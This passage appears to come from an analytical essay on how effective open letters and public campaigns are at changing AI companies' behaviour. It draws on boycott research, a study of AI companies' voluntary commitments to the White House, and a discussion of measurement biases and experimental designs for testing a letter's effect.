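One explanation is the cost of the demand. Toyota, one of the companies in King's study, withdrew an advertisement that Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition considered racist, and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. This cost Toyota far less than a six-month pause would have cost OpenAI, and Toyota did not have to worry about whether its rivals would follow.

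The most successful boycotts typically concentrated on a single prominent company, as Vox's reports and the campaign against OpenAI's restructuring did. The pause letter was addressed to every laboratory, so no single company bore the blame for refusing. Because the companies compete, a demand to slow down has to cover all of them, but public pressure works best on one at a time.

A quarter is probably too optimistic for AI letters. Companies may fear a boycott because it threatens their brand or share price, but most letters contain no threat. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares when most of the letters appeared, so bad press could not lower their share price, though it could if they listed.

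Companies can also respond without conceding anything. McDonnell and King describe how boycotted companies publicise their good deeds, which dilutes the accusation without admitting that the activists have a point. In 1990, for example, Burger King answered a Christian group's boycott over the television programmes it sponsored with newspaper advertisements defending "traditional American values on television". OpenAI responded similarly to the right-to-warn letter by expressing pride in its safety record. King suggested in 2017 that companies might do better to "wait it out", because so many controversies were competing for attention. Google did roughly this in April 2026.

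Research on boycotts applies only indirectly to employees. Kellogg Insight's *How do activists create change?* reports King's finding that activist shareholders affect a company's long-term financial performance more than boycotters do, because financial analysts think shareholders have inside knowledge. Employees have inside knowledge too, so their warnings should carry more weight than a consumer's. King also found that chief executives who speak out on public issues do so because they think employees want it, according to CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists* (2021). This suggests that managers care what their staff think, though giving a speech costs a company much less than giving up a military contract.

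The number of signatories may also matter more in an employee letter than in a consumer petition, because a thousand engineers could stop a project, while a thousand extra consumers rarely change a company's income. So the weak effect of numbers in the boycott studies does not contradict what happened at Google in 2018. Google's later reversal shows that employees can lose this leverage, which a study would miss if it recorded only whether a company conceded.

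Governments can strengthen or weaken the pressure that campaigns put on companies. McDonnell and colleagues found that boycotted companies received fewer government contracts and fewer invitations to appear before Congress, and that politicians returned more of the companies' campaign contributions. Officials apparently wanted to keep their distance from controversial companies. In 2026 the Pentagon instead penalised Anthropic for holding to limits that many AI employees supported. The boycott research gave no reason to expect this, since it assumes that a company gains support in government by avoiding controversy.

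### How well AI companies keep their promises

A letter that wins a promise has reached the third of the four levels of effect, but the promise may still not change what the company does. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail the eight commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies made them that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

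The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models for dangerous behaviour. A company scored a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

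Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a score of 53% does not mean that companies broke 47% of their promises. A company may have good reasons not to describe how it protects its model weights, for example. Some commitments also made little sense for companies that mostly do not develop models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading developers, each scored at least 60%, perhaps partly because the commitments suited their business.

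High scores do not prove that the promises changed anything either, because a company that was already testing its models in 2022 would score the point without doing anything new. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done six months after making a commitment, so that outsiders can tell whether the commitment led to anything new. They also want commitments to be precise and to specify what evidence would show compliance.

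The case histories partly support the recommendation about precision. Google could defend its late safety report in 2025 because the Seoul commitments set no deadline. But Google's ban on weapons work and Anthropic's pledge to pause were fairly precise, and both companies withdrew them. Both promises were still in force when Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024, so their scorecard could not show whether the promises would last.

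### Why letters look stronger or weaker than they are

People remember the letters that made news, which can make letters seem more successful than they are. King's sample had the same problem because it included only boycotts that had appeared in at least one of five national newspapers. To use invented numbers, if activists published 200 letters, the press noticed 20 and 5 of those succeeded, the success rate would be 25% among the noticed letters but could be as low as 2.5% among all 200.

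Selection can also hide successes. If employees show managers a draft and the managers give way, nobody publishes the letter and historians never count it. Many activists write an open letter only after private requests have failed, so published letters tend to go to the most stubborn recipients. Both effects make letters look less effective than they are, but it is hard to know whether they outweigh the opposite bias from forgotten failures.

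Timing usually makes letters look more influential than they were. In December 2022, about 7% of participants in the Existential Risk Observatory's research named AI as a possible cause of extinction before they had seen any material on it. By April 2023 the figure was about 12%. The pause letter came out between those dates, but so did GPT-4 and months of news about ChatGPT. Support for regulating AI among local officials in the United States also rose, from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023. Opinion would therefore have moved in the desired direction after any letter published in the spring of 2023, whether or not the letter had any effect.

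Small effects on the political agenda are almost impossible to detect. If an open letter raised an important bill's chance of becoming law from 10% to 12%, that would be a valuable achievement, but most such bills would still fail, and those that passed would probably have passed anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need to compare about 3,800 bills backed by a letter with 3,800 similar bills without one. There have been only a handful of major AI bills, so the lack of a visible effect on legislation is weak evidence that the letters had none.

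### How researchers could measure a letter's effect

A public register would keep failed letters from being forgotten. Organisers would enter each letter on the day it was published, with its addressee, demand and deadline, and a year later researchers would record what the addressee had done. It would include letters that got no press coverage, but would still miss drafts that succeeded in private.

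To measure the letter's effect on the public, researchers would need the organisers' cooperation before publication. They could randomly assign participants to four groups.

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| A | An article about AI that has nothing to do with the letter |
| B | The letter without its signatories |
| C | The letter with its signatories |
| D | The letter with its signatories and a reply from the companies |

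The difference between A and B would measure the effect of the argument, and the difference between B and C would measure the added effect of the names. D would show how much of the effect remains after a rebuttal. Participants would say whether they supported the demand and estimate how many experts and fellow citizens did, since a letter might create common knowledge without changing anyone's opinion. The researchers would ask again a month later, as Zhang recommends.

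Experiments on open letters should also measure behaviour. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied attitudes to AI and automation among 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and recorded whether participants signed petitions on Change.org. An effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would be small but worth knowing about. An experiment with about 1,600 people in each of four groups would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size between any two groups. That is 6,400 people in all, fewer than that study had. The main practical risk is a leak, since the pause letter leaked before its organisers were ready.

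Officials are harder to study. Researchers could send the letter, with an offer of a briefing, to a random half of several hundred state legislators and later compare the bills each half sponsored. But the other half could still read about the letter in the newspapers, so the comparison would measure only the effect of delivering it directly.

There are too few leading AI companies for a randomized experiment. Instead, before a letter is published, independent forecasters could estimate how likely each company is to meet the demand anyway. Interviews and internal documents could then show whether managers discussed the letter when they made their decision. The documents would be better evidence, because managers may credit a letter to look responsive, or deny its influence to avoid encouraging another.
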